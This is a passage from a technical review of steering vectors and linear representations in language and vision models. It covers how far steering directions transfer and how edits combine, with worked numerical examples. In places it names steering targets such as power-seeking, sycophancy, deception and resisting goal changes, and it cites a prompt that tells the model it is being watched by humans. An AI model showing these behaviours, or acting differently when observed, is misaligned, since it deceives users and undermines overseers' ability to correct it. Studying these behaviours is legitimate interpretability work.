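Models with more consistent directions within settings also had more consistent directions across them. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank all the models identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was lowest for ripe to unripe, at 0.38, and highest for dog to horse, at 0.89. Sonthalia and colleagues see this as a sign that better models converge on directions that hold in every setting. But some of the correlation is built into the measure, because by the formula above, a model with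 less scattered offsets scores higher on both measures even if its directions for different settings are no more alike.

That can't explain the contrast between CLIP and the supervised model. The two scored almost equally within the dots setting, at 0.51 and 0.50, but the spheres direction reached 0.21 on dots in CLIP and was undetectable in the supervised model.

Sonthalia and colleagues also used a direction from one setting to classify images in another, after estimating the midpoint between the two groups from five images of each. Accuracy was higher in models whose directions were more consistent across settings (τ between 0.53 and 0.77 for the three changes they plotted). This suggests that a direction found in one setting can help detect a property in another, which is less demanding than editing it.

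### Steering vectors that act backwards

In language models, directions can transfer poorly even to new examples of the same kind. Tan and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how a steering vector's effect varies from one input to the next. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as seeking power, accepting changes to one's goals or flattering the user. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector by taking the mean activation at answers that showed the behaviour and subtracting the mean at answers that didn't.

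They then added the vector to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its original length. At each strength, they recorded the log odds of the intended answer against the other one. Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these values. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the intended answer less likely.

Every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes, and in several sets of questions almost half of the inputs did. The average slope could still be positive, so a positive average does not show that the vector will work on a particular question.

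Part of the variation came from how the question presented the answers. A vector might work well when the intended answer was "(B)" and badly when it was "(A)", and the effect of some vectors depended on whether the intended answer was "Yes" or "No". If the behaviour contributes 0.3 to the slope and the letter adds or subtracts 0.5, the slope is 0.8 for half of the questions and −0.2 for the rest. The average slope is still 0.3, but the vector moves half of the inputs the wrong way.

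Tan and colleagues balanced the examples by randomising which letter went with each answer. This should have removed the letter's influence from the vector, but the results still depended on the letter, and the favoured letter differed between behaviours. In many datasets, most of the variation had some other, unknown cause.

Steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model. Although Llama and Qwen differ in size, design and training data, the rank correlation between their steerability scores was 0.77.

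### Predicting reliability from the training pairs

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. In a longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for measurements of the training pairs that would predict which vectors are reliable.

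A shortage of examples was not the main cause. Braun normally used 250 pairs, and for most behaviours a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one from 500.

Directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual offsets and the steering vector, was a better predictor. When offsets point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average, the steering vector, is short. The offsets were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If a behaviour's offsets all have the same length, the average cosine equals the steering vector's length divided by that length, which gives about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

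The other predictor was how well the steering vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun projected both groups onto the vector and calculated

*d*′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the groups' average positions and σ₊ and σ₋ their standard deviations. Behaviours with a higher *d*′ had larger steering effects and fewer inputs that moved backwards. Bas and Novak found no such relation in their 50 behaviours, but they measured the distance between the groups without dividing by the spread within them, and they scored free text instead of multiple-choice answers.

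For the six most steerable behaviours, steering raised the log-odds of the intended answer by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. This multiplies the odds by about 8 to 23. But steering lowered the odds for 9.5 to 22.5% of these behaviours' inputs, and for about half of the inputs for the six least steerable behaviours.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. A simpler explanation is also consistent with the experiments. The two prompts in a training pair differ in their last word, such as "A" against "B", so each offset includes the difference between the letters. The sign of this difference varies from pair to pair, so it cancels in the average, but it still makes the offsets agree less in direction. Suppose the behaviour adds the same vector of length 1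 to every offset, and the letters add a perpendicular part of length 3.9. Each offset will then be about four times as long as the average of all the offsets, even though the behaviour's direction is constant.

Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Some left out the final answer and added an instruction before the question to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Their offsets agreed much more closely, and ten pairs were often enough for a stable vector. Yet in every version, 29 to 43% of inputs still moved the wrong way. The offsets may have agreed so well partly because every pair contained the same difference in instructions. High agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours tested in the same way, but changing the prompts can raise it without improving the vector.

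### Changed prompts and conversations

Tan and colleagues tested the third level of transfer by adding a sentence to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For instance, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans" when the vector was meant to push the model in the opposite direction. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompt were usually easy to steer with the new one (rank correlation 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen). Steering was weaker on average with the new prompt.

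Directions transferred better between prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer was weak in Llama (−0.26) and somewhat stronger in Qwen (−0.46). This is inconvenient because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it wouldn't otherwise do.

A conversation can change more than the strength of the effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish true from false answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the probe wouldn't just detect the answer the model was expected to give.

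They then gave the model an existing conversation in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness. The probe still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but its scores reversed for questions about consciousness, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Answers that had counted as false now scored as more factual than those that had counted as true. In a scripted argument between two AI systems, the scores switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science-fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect.

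The model's own answers changed too, with its accuracy on the questions about consciousness falling from 86% to 36% after the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. On this account, the direction may not have moved. It could represent something closer to "true according to the current speaker", which matches factual truth in ordinary prompts but differs from it in role play.

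Lampinen and colleagues found that adding the same vector could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, though not in every conversation they tried. Smaller models changed less, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed little, so tests on small models may underestimate the problem. The evidence comes from only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be extreme.

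### Directions borrowed from other languages

Metaphors and idioms are a hard test of transfer because their wording differs so much between languages. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages by taking the difference of means between figurative sentences and literal image captions. They then used each vector to steer four language models as the models continued captions in the other languages.

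Across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech, the share of continuations with the intended figure rose from 12.1% to 20.4%. It rose significantly in 233 combinations and fell significantly in six. Metaphor gained the most, at 17.2 percentage points on average, while sarcasm gained only 1.0. Liu and colleagues tested random vectors within each language and found that they had little effect.

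A sound direction can fail to transfer because the model has trouble producing the desired kind of text. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from Bengali raised the figurative share in other languages by 18.9 points on average, but vectors from other languages had no effect on Bengali text, and Bengali's own vector added only 1.8 points. When Liu and colleagues asked for figurative Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced it 21% of the time and another model, Ministral, 61% of the time. Qwen3-8B therefore seems to have trouble writing figurative Bengali whatever the source of the vector.

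Liu and colleagues averaged the vectors from all the languages except the one they were testing, to find out what the languages have in common. They also took the tested language's own vector and removed its projection onto this average, leaving only the part specific to that language. They added all the vectors at the same length. Some of the results for Qwen3-8B are shown below, as the percentage of continuations with the intended figure.

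| Language of the text | No steering | Own vector | Average of other languages | Own vector without the shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 21.9 | 29.8 | 8.6 |
| Spanish | 5.4 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 7.6 | 23.2 | 16.7 | 19.5 |

In 15 of the 24 combinations of model and language, the average of the other languages' vectors did at least as well as the language's own vector. Removing the shared part made the language's own vector worse in all 24. The part specific to a language can still be useful, as it was for Italian.

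The shared part may not be specific to metaphor or irony. Averages of vectors for other figures of speech also increased the intended figure, so some of the effect could come from a general difference between literary sentences and plain captions. But the average gains remained positive when Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal sentences from the same sources as the figurative ones.

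Sentiment directions also seem to depend little on which languages supply the examples. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared directions from English word lists with directions from lists in several languages. For English text, the success rate ranged from about 45% to 95% across three models, but the choice of list changed it by less than one percentage point in each model.

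Other apparent cases of transfer do only slightly better than a random baseline. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested vectors that represent a language on mathematics problems in 12 languages. Average accuracy was 65.9% with a language's own vector, 63.6% with the vector of the most similar language, and 62.4% with a random vector of the same length, tuned in the same way. However, vectors computed from a different task in the same language worked as well as those computed from the mathematics problems.

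### No shared direction, or a poor estimate of one

A vector found in one setting may fail in another because the model has no common direction for the property. Alternatively, the model may have a common direction that the vector doesn't match, because each setting's average offset combines that direction with something specific to the setting. Either explanation could also account for the rotating directions in satellite embeddings.

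Averaging vectors from several settings can help decide between these explanations, because the parts specific to each setting should partly cancel while the shared part remains. Liu and colleagues' results fit the second explanation for figurative language. Each of their vectors came from hundreds of examples, so averaging probably removed features of a particular language or collection of texts more than it removed random error.

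In the vision encoder CLIP, the direction from two to three in one setting has an average cosine of 0.29 with the direction in another. By a similar calculation, averaging the directions from three settings, after giving them equal lengths, would raise the cosine with the fourth to about 0.40. In SigLIP, another vision encoder, the cosine would rise from 0.42 to 0.54. These models appear to have a partly shared direction, which is estimated poorly from a single setting. Even the averaged vector would be far from exact, so any available examples from the target setting are still worth using.

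For the supervised model, averaging would hardly help. Even if the directions from every pair of settings had a cosine of 0.1, about the highest value found, the average of three directions would have a cosine of only 0.16 with the fourth. The first explanation fits better here, at least for the final embeddings, the only ones Sonthalia and colleagues tested.

The backwards effects in Tan and colleagues' experiments are harder to attribute to either explanation because they occur among questions of the same kind. Averaging over different ways of writing the prompts might remove them, but averaging over more questions wouldn't, because the vectors had already stabilised. Vectors from Braun's seven prompt versions were about equally effective despite having cosine similarities as low as 0.07, which could happen if each contained a small useful part and a large part specific to its prompts.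 If the useful part is the same in all of them, their average should steer more reliably than any single version. If the average does no better, the behaviour probably needs different vectors for different inputs.

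## Adding several edits together

A vector that makes streets wet and a vector that turns day into night can each work well alone but fail when added together. Rain changes a street differently at night, when wet asphalt reflects the lamps, so the embedding of a wet street at night may not equal the embedding of a dry daytime street plus the two separate offsets. The fifth premise of the argument for editing is that the two are equal. In some cases they are, to within measurement noise. In others, the sum leaves out an important part of the combined change.

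### Measuring what the sum leaves out

Take two yes-or-no properties, with *z*₁ and *z*₂ equal to 1 where an input has the property and 0 where it doesn't. One can always write the four embeddings as

*e*(*x*) = *u* + *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*w*

where *u* is the embedding with neither property, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the offsets for adding each property alone. The last vector, *w*, is the interaction term, which appears only when both properties are present. Additive composition means that *w* is zero. Rearranging the four cases gives

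*w* = *e*(both) − *e*(first only) − *e*(second only) + *e*(neither).

This calculation is called the parallelogram test. "King − man + woman" is an example, with "man" as the base. The gap between its result and "queen" is the interaction between royalty and gender. The same *w* is also the difference between the wetness offsets at night and by day, so an interaction violates the fourth premise as well as the fifth.

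Suppose the base is at (0, 0), the two single edits lead to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true combination is at (1.4, 0.7). Adding the edits gives (1, 1). The interaction, which is the true combination minus this sum, is (0.4, −0.3). Its length is 0.5, about 32% of the true vector's. The prediction can still look successful despite this error, because the cosine between the predicted and true vectors is 0.95.

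Both scores improve if all four embeddings share a large common part, even when the interaction stays the same. For example, adding (10, 0) to each point lowers the error to about 4% of the true vector's length and raises the cosine above 0.999. Dividing the error by the distance from the base to the true combination instead gives 32% with or without the added vector.

The size of the error also depends on whether the researcher predicts the fourth point from the other three or fits all four. In the example, the best additive fit to all four points spreads the interaction evenly across them, so it misses each by only 0.125 and explains 97% of the variance. A prediction from only the base and the two single edits still misses the combination by 0.5.

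The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten properties have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each combination could have its own interaction term. Suppose that the offsets are perpendicular and equally long, and that only pairs interact, all equally strongly and in unrelated directions. Then the error, as a fraction of the length of the whole change, is twice as large for five edits as for two.

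### Sums of words, sentences and users

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) looked for additive composition in the text embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP's text encoder processes all the words of a phrase together, so each word's contribution depends on the words around it. For example, in "a photo of a green house", "house" influences the meaning of "green", presumably because of greenhouses.

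They therefore replaced the embeddings of real words with "ideal words". The ideal word for "green" is a weighted average of the embeddings of longer phrases that contain it, which cancels much of what is specific to any one object, such as a house. Sums of ideal words often approximated the embeddings of whole phrases well. With five colours and four objects, nine ideal words and a shared base vector can approximate the embeddings of all 20 phrases. The sum still misses the interaction between "green" and "house", because averaging removes it from the ideal word but not from the embedding of the phrase "green house".

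CLIP's image embeddings are partly additive too, as the experiments by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh showed.

A stricter test is to predict combinations left out of the fit. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, did this for three kinds of data. They labelled each item with its attributes, held one item out, and estimated a vector for each attribute from all the others. They then added the vectors for the missing item's attributes to predict its embedding.

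For sentences, they took 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, labelled with concepts such as location, theatre name and film genre, and averaged the embeddings of sentences with the same concepts. For users of a film website, they took embeddings learned from ratings and averaged them within each of 14 groups defined by gender and age. For words, they split 278 long words into roots and suffixes, such as "weight", "y" and "ly" for "weightily".

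| Embedding | Predicted item | Cosine with the true embedding | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | average sentence | 0.78 | 63% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | average sentence | 0.78 | 63% |
| Llama 2 | average sentence | 0.94 | 35% |
| Film ratings | average user | 0.97 | 24% |
| word2vec | single word | 0.44 | 90% |

The last column follows from the cosine. If a prediction has a cosine of *c* with the true embedding, its error is at least √(1 − *c*²) times that embedding's length, even with the best rescaling.

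Llama 2's high cosine is less impressive than it looks, because it was still 0.82 when Guo and colleagues shuffled the labels. For the other two sentence models, shuffling lowered the cosine to 0.49. An untrained version of BERT, a language model, scored 0.988 with both correct and shuffled labels, because all its embeddings were nearly identical.

A fairer comparison is to search for the combinations of concepts nearest to the prediction. With Sentence-BERT, the correct combination was among the nearest five 59% of the time, compared with 4% after shuffling. The sum therefore contains a lot of information about unseen combinations, but it often isn't accurate enough to pick out the right one.

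Some of the remaining error has causes other than interaction. The labels overlap; Guo and colleagues note that a theatre's name can indicate its location. The labels are also incomplete, so a prediction based on them misses whatever they omit, whereas the parallelogram test cancels anything that stays the same in all four inputs.

A cruder version of the test adds the embeddings of two or three concepts and compares the sum with the embedding of those concepts written together. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, did this with OmniBind, which embeds text and images in one space. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 for pairs and 0.53 for triplets. They take this as evidence of additive structure, noting that synonyms of "car" had an average cosine similarity of only 0.35 with one another.

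The evidence is weak. If the two concepts have perpendicular embeddings of equal length, a phrase whose average cosine with them is only 0.43 has a cosine of 0.61 with their sum. The test also adds the two embeddings without subtracting a base, so anything common to all texts is counted twice. Subtracting the embedding of a neutral text would correct this.

### Why the cleanest cases are clean

The most accurate sums come from a model of simple shapes. Haluška, Solinas and colleagues (*Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects*, 2026) trained a set encoder, a network that turns a set of any size into one vector. Each set consisted of points scattered at random over a ring. The encoder had to summarise the set in 16 numbers that a decoder could use to draw new points on the same ring. Each ring has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a radius, and a width relative to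 the radius.

They embedded a ring, then embedded it again with one property raised and again with a different one raised, and used the parallelogram to predict the embedding with both raised. The predicted and true embeddings had a cosine above 0.999. The error was 3.1% of the true embedding's length when the two positions were raised, and 4.2% when vertical position and width were raised. Each set is a random sample of 512 points, and sampling noise alone produces an error of about 3.9%, so any interaction between the properties was too small to detect. The decoder also drew the correct ring from each predicted vector.

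Raising the radius and the relative width together, along with horizontal position, gave an error of 24%, and the decoded ring was visibly too thin. A ring's thickness is its radius times its relative width. Suppose the radius rises from 1 to 1.5 and the relative width from 0.2 to 0.4. The thickness starts at 0.2. Changing only the radius makes it 0.3, and changing only the relative width makes it 0.4. Adding the two changes gives 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.5, but the true thickness is 0.6.

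Haluška and colleagues conclude that no additive code can represent a product. That holds for thickness, which is radius times relative width, but not for its logarithm, which is the sum of their logarithms. Word vectors built from logarithms of co-occurrence ratios form better parallelograms for the same reason. An encoder could also store radius and relative width separately and leave the multiplication to the decoder. So whether two properties interact depends partly on what the model has learned to store.

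The experiment favours addition in other ways. Position, radius and width vary independently, so the training data includes every kind of combination and has no correlations between them for the encoder to learn. These three properties also describe a ring completely. Finally, the encoder averages its codes for the individual points, which suits shifts in position because moving every point right and then up moves their average by the sum of the two shifts.

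Photographs and sentences have none of these advantages. The film users, the cleanest of Guo and colleagues' cases, have one, because averaging over everyone in a group removes most individual differences. But an editor usually starts from one user or photograph, not a group average.

Sometimes a result is clean because researchers look at only part of the embedding. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) fed sentences such as "The cup is above the table" to a small version of Llama 3.2. They averaged the activations for each spatial relation, then compared the sum of the averages for "above" and "left" with the average for "diagonally above and to the left".

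Across four such diagonals, the mean cosine between the sum and the true vector was 0.99 in a subspace of a few principal components, but only 0.40 in the full space. If the two vectors are unrelated outside the subspace, only about 40% of their squared length lies inside it. Adding the full vectors also adds their components outside the subspace.

Even within the subspace, the sum had the wrong length. For "above and left", the angle between the two vectors was less than one degree, but they were 7.5 units apart, about half their distance of 14.5 in the full space. Because their directions were so similar, nearly all of that gap must be a difference in length. Cosine similarity doesn't measure length, but an edit needs the right length to reach its target.

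Tehenan and colleagues also steered the model with directions from the subspace and asked it where an object was. It gave the intended answer in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". Each edit changed one relation, so the results don't show that adding two directions would produce the answer "above and to the left".

### Which colour belongs to which object

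Suppose that the embedding of a scene is exactly the sum of one vector for each property in it. A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere then has the embedding

*u* + red + cube + blue + sphere.

If an embedding is only a sum of separate properties, a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere has the same embedding as one with a blue cube and a red sphere, because both have the same four properties. The sum doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape. Matching properties to objects is called binding.

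CLIP is known for failing to pair colours with the right objects when it matches images to captions. This failure is usually called *bag-of-words* behaviour, because the model seems to use the words but ignore their arrangement. But *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that image embeddings and text embeddings each contain the correct pairings, though the two encoders represent them in ways that don't match.

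In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) explain how both findings can be true. They found that the embedding of a two-object scene is close to a sum of two object vectors, for example one for "red cube" and one for "blue sphere". Such sums explained about 75 to 84% of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings on three collections of computer-generated scenes, and at least 90% in its text embeddings.

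This allows an edit that replaces one object's whole vector with another's. To turn the red cube blue, they subtracted the vector for "red cube" and added the vector for "blue cube". On one collection of rendered scenes, a probe identified the objects correctly after the edit in 98% of cases when the object vectors were averaged from scenes containing two objects, but in only 86% when they came from pictures of the object alone. For text, the same change lowered accuracy from 99% to 69%. An object's vector therefore differs somewhat depending on whether another object is present.

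Swapping whole objects can work even if the vector for "red cube" isn't the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube". In CLIP, Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule for computing an object's vector from its properties, and they think the model largely memorises the combinations. That would explain why the image and text encoders disagree, since each can memorise the combinations differently.

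They also trained small models from scratch on artificial scenes. With enough combinations in the training data, the models correctly matched images to descriptions even for objects they had never seen. The models multiplied properties as well as adding them. This doesn't conflict with the proof that generalisation requires additive embeddings, because that proof only covers inputs with one value for each property, and a scene with two objects can have two colours.

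A simple code shows how multiplication helps. Colour is 1 for red and −1 for blue, shape is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and each object's code consists of its colour, its shape and their product.

| Object | Vector |
|---|---|
| red cube | (1, 1, 1) |
| blue sphere | (−1, −1, 1) |
| blue cube | (−1, 1, −1) |
| red sphere | (1, −1, −1) |

The red cube and blue sphere add up to (0, 0, 2), and the blue cube and red sphere add up to (0, 0, −2), so the third number distinguishes the two scenes. But turning the cube from red to blue means adding (−2, 0, −2), while turning the sphere from red to blue means adding (−2, 0, 2), which is perpendicular to the first offset. The third number lets the model bind colours to shapes, but it also prevents any single vector from changing red to blue correctly for both objects.

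### Negation and idioms

Negation also works by multiplication. Suppose an embedding had one number for wetness, with "wet" at 1 and "dry" at −1, and that "not wet" meant dry and "not dry" meant wet. Inserting "not" before "wet" changes the number by −2, and so does replacing "wet" with "dry". Adding both changes to 1 gives −3 for "not dry", but the correct value is 1. The interaction is therefore 4, twice as large as either edit and in the opposite direction.

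In real language, "not wet" is vaguer than "dry", so the numbers would be less extreme. But no single vector for "not" can work for both words, just as none can work for "opposite of". Sentence-BERT's errors with negated sentences suggest that adding "not" may barely change an embedding. Uselis and colleagues cite work that attributes some of CLIP's failures to negation too.

Guo and colleagues give other examples in which the meaning of a phrase isn't the sum of the meanings of its words, such as "hot dog", "give up" and sarcastic praise. Idioms are less of a problem for an editor than negation, because a model can store "hot dog" as a unit with its own vector, but it can't do that for every sentence someone might negate.

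### How overlap changes a sum of steering vectors

Steering a language model towards two behaviours at once usually means adding two separately estimated vectors to an activation. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is *c*, their sum has length √(2 + 2*c*) and moves the activation by 1 + *c* along each of them. Dividing the sum by 1 + *c* gives a step of length √(2/(1 + *c*)), which moves the activation by one unit along each.

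*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured cosines between vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14 of a small Llama model. The cosine was 0.46 between casual and empathetic, and −0.45 between concise and expert.

| Pair | Cosine | Length of the sum | Movement along each vector | Step needed for a full unit along each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| casual, empathetic | 0.46 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 1.17 |
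| perpendicular vectors | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| concise, expert | −0.45 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 1.91 |

Adding "concise" and "expert" at their usual strengths would move the activation only about half as far as intended along each vector. Increasing the strengths restores the movement but risks garbled output. For "casual" and "empathetic", the usual strengths are too high. If the vectors haven't been rescaled, a long one also dominates the sum. Among five personality traits, the longest vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14.

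### Rotating instead of adding

*ORBIT* replaces most of the addition with a rotation. For each property *k*, it uses the difference of means, scaled to length 1 and written *b*ₖ, and a second direction that captures most of the remaining variation between matched pairs. The directions for all the properties span a small subspace. At each step of the response, the method processes the activation *h* as follows.

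1. Calculate *b*ₖ · *h* for each property. If none of these is negative, leave the activation alone.
2. Otherwise, give each property a weight of max(0, −*b*ₖ · *h*), so that only properties the activation points away from count.
3. Add up the vectors *b*ₖ with these weights to get a target direction.
4. Turn the part of *h* inside the subspace to point in the target direction without changing its length, and leave the rest of *h* unchanged.

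If two properties have perpendicular vectors and the activation has coordinates (−3, −4) along them, the weights are 3 and 4, and the rotation changes the coordinates to (3, 4) while keeping the length at 5. An optional last step, called the boost, adds another vector for each property that needed correcting.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared this with adding differences of means. They used the five tones and five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy), steering one, two or three at a time. GPT-4o-mini rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each response showed the intended properties. These are the average gains over unsteered Llama-3.2-3B.

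| Properties steered at once | Tones, addition | Tones, *ORBIT* | Traits, addition | Traits, *ORBIT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.31 | 1.26 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.83 |

Rotation was clearly better than addition for traits. For tones, both methods lost most of their effect when three were combined, and addition scored slightly higher in the two larger models. The average also doesn't show failures on individual tones. In Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three fell by about a point with either method.

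Some of the decline may come from how the judge scores answers. Every tone appears equally often among the singles, pairs and triplets, so the average score for unsteered answers should be about the same, but it rose from 3.80 for single tones to 5.06 for pairs and 5.22 for triplets. The judge rates all the intended tones in one request, which may affect its scores. Comparisons within a row of the table are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

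The comparison doesn't isolate rotation either. Ghasemi and colleagues rotated the activation at every layer but added vectors at only one, since repeated addition damages the output. They think rotation works on resistant traits because it can be applied at every layer. Much of the gain also came from the boost, which is itself an addition. For pairs of traits in Qwen-2.5-7B, the score rose from 1.66 without steering to 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost.

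For the opposed pair, concise and expert, the full method raised conciseness from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69. The gains may be small because the two tones conflict. The prompts for the expert tone asked for technical vocabulary and references to research, which lengthen the text, so a vector for expertise probably contains some verbosity.

### Separate layers for separate properties

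In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots tested combined steering by summing the vectors for several behaviours and adding the result at one place in the model. They found this "largely unsuccessful", as quoted by Ghasemi and colleagues. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) suspected that the choice of layers and strengths caused the problem, because different properties respond best at different depths.

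In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model answer English questions briefly and in another language by adding two vectors. The language vector was the difference of means between texts in that language and English texts. The conciseness vector came from 540 prompts with and without an instruction such as "Be concise". The researchers tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then added both, each at a layer and strength that had worked well. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14.

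Kang and colleagues conclude that the two properties combine under these conditions. The results were best in Qwen2.5-14B, where most languages scored high, and weakest in Llama-3.1-8B. But they varied a lot between languages and were generally worse than asking the model for a short answer in the target language. One answer the researchers present as a success is a terse statement about vaccines, written in ungrammatical German.

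The measure of conciseness may account for some of the variation. It compares the lengths of the steered and unsteered answers in tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. If the unsteered answer is in English and the target language needs 50% more tokens to express the same thing, the steered answer has to drop a third of its content before it counts as shorter.

These results make the earlier failure look less general, but they don't prove that using separate layers solved the problem. Van der Weij and co-authors combined abstract safety-related behaviours, which may be harder to combine than language and length.

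### Does a low cosine explain success?

Kang and colleagues found that the language and conciseness vectors were nearly perpendicular in most layers but had a slightly positive cosine in late ones. They suggest that vectors may need to be perpendicular to combine, and that the overlap in late layers made this pair less reliable. They call their evidence for this preliminary.

The overlap in late layers is a doubtful explanation because both vectors entered the model earlier, where their cosine was closer to zero. A slight positive cosine would also make the vectors reinforce each other rather than cancel. The cosine between the original vectors is also the wrong comparison, because eight layers have transformed the effect of the language vector by the time the conciseness vector enters at layer 14.

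Offsets don't have to be perpendicular to add correctly. Suppose the interaction is zero and the offsets for two properties are (1, 0) and (−0.45, 0.89), with a cosine of −0.45. Adding both gives (0.55, 0.89), which is exactly where the combination lies. The sum is shorter than it would be if the offsets were perpendicular, but its length is correct, and stretching it to make up for the overlap would overshoot the combination.

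Perpendicular offsets don't guarantee that edits will add correctly either. In the example at the start of this section, the single edits (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, but their sum still missed the true combination by 32%. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular in spaces this large, so the edits in many combinations would have a low cosine whether or not the combination worked.

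Overlap between vectors is a better warning sign when it comes from flaws in the vectors. If the examples used to compute the expertise vector cause it to include verbosity, adding it works against conciseness, and its cosine with the conciseness vector is negative. Recomputing it from matched pairs of answers of equal length could remove the verbosity. If the overlap remained, it might reflect how the model represents the two properties, and removing it by projection could make the edit worse.

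Applying the parallelogram test to behaviour could separate these explanations. For each pair of vectors, a researcher would score the model's answers with neither vector, with each alone and with both, then calculate the interaction in the scores. If low cosines explain success, the interactions should be small for perpendicular pairs and larger for overlapping ones, even when the vectors are added at the same layer. The scores would need room to rise. An answer already rated 9 out of 10 for expertise can't gain two more points, and that limit would look like an interaction even if the activations added perfectly.

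## When the representation is curved

The sixth premise of the argument for editing is that the rest of the model can use the edited embedding. This can be false even when the vector points in exactly the right direction. The premise is most doubtful for ordered properties such as days of the week, ages or the average of a list of numbers, because their embeddings often lie along a curve and a straight step leaves it. The fourth premise is also doubtful here, because the direction along a curve changes from point to point.

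### The circle of weekdays

A manifold is a set of points that looks flat if you zoom in far enough. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, since a short piece of it is almost a straight line, and the surface of the Earth is a two-dimensional one. The tangent direction at a point on a curve is the direction the curve runs at that point. It is the same everywhere on a straight line, but turns steadily as you move around a circle.

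Engels and co-authors reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Each day is then about 51.4 degrees past the previous one, so Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43).

The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both 0.81 away. That is almost as far as the 0.87 between neighbouring days, so the midpoint isn't really near any day.

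The offset for "one day later" is (−0.38, 0.78) from Monday to Tuesday and (0, −0.87) from Thursday to Friday. The cosine between these offsets is −0.90, and the tangent directions at Monday and Thursday have the same cosine. Adding Monday's offset to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and back towards Wednesday.

Averaging the offsets between consecutive days of the week doesn't give a usable "next day" direction, because the average is zero. Seven one-day steps lead back to the start, so the seven offsets add up to zero. The same is true of a closed loop of any shape.

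Shorter steps stay closer to the curve. On a circle of radius *r*, a step of length *s* along the tangent ends √(*r*² + *s*²) from the centre, which for small steps is about *s*²/(2*r*) outside the circle. Halving the step therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. On the weekday circle, a step of 0.2 ends 0.02 outside the circle, while a step of 0.9, roughly one day, ends 0.35 outside.

### Steering along a fitted curve

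If straight steps fail because they leave the curve, steps that follow it should do better. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

They took activations from layer 28, near the end of the model, and kept the first 64 principal components. For each answer, they averaged the activations from all questions with that answer. They then drew a smooth curve through the averages, closing it into a loop for days and months.

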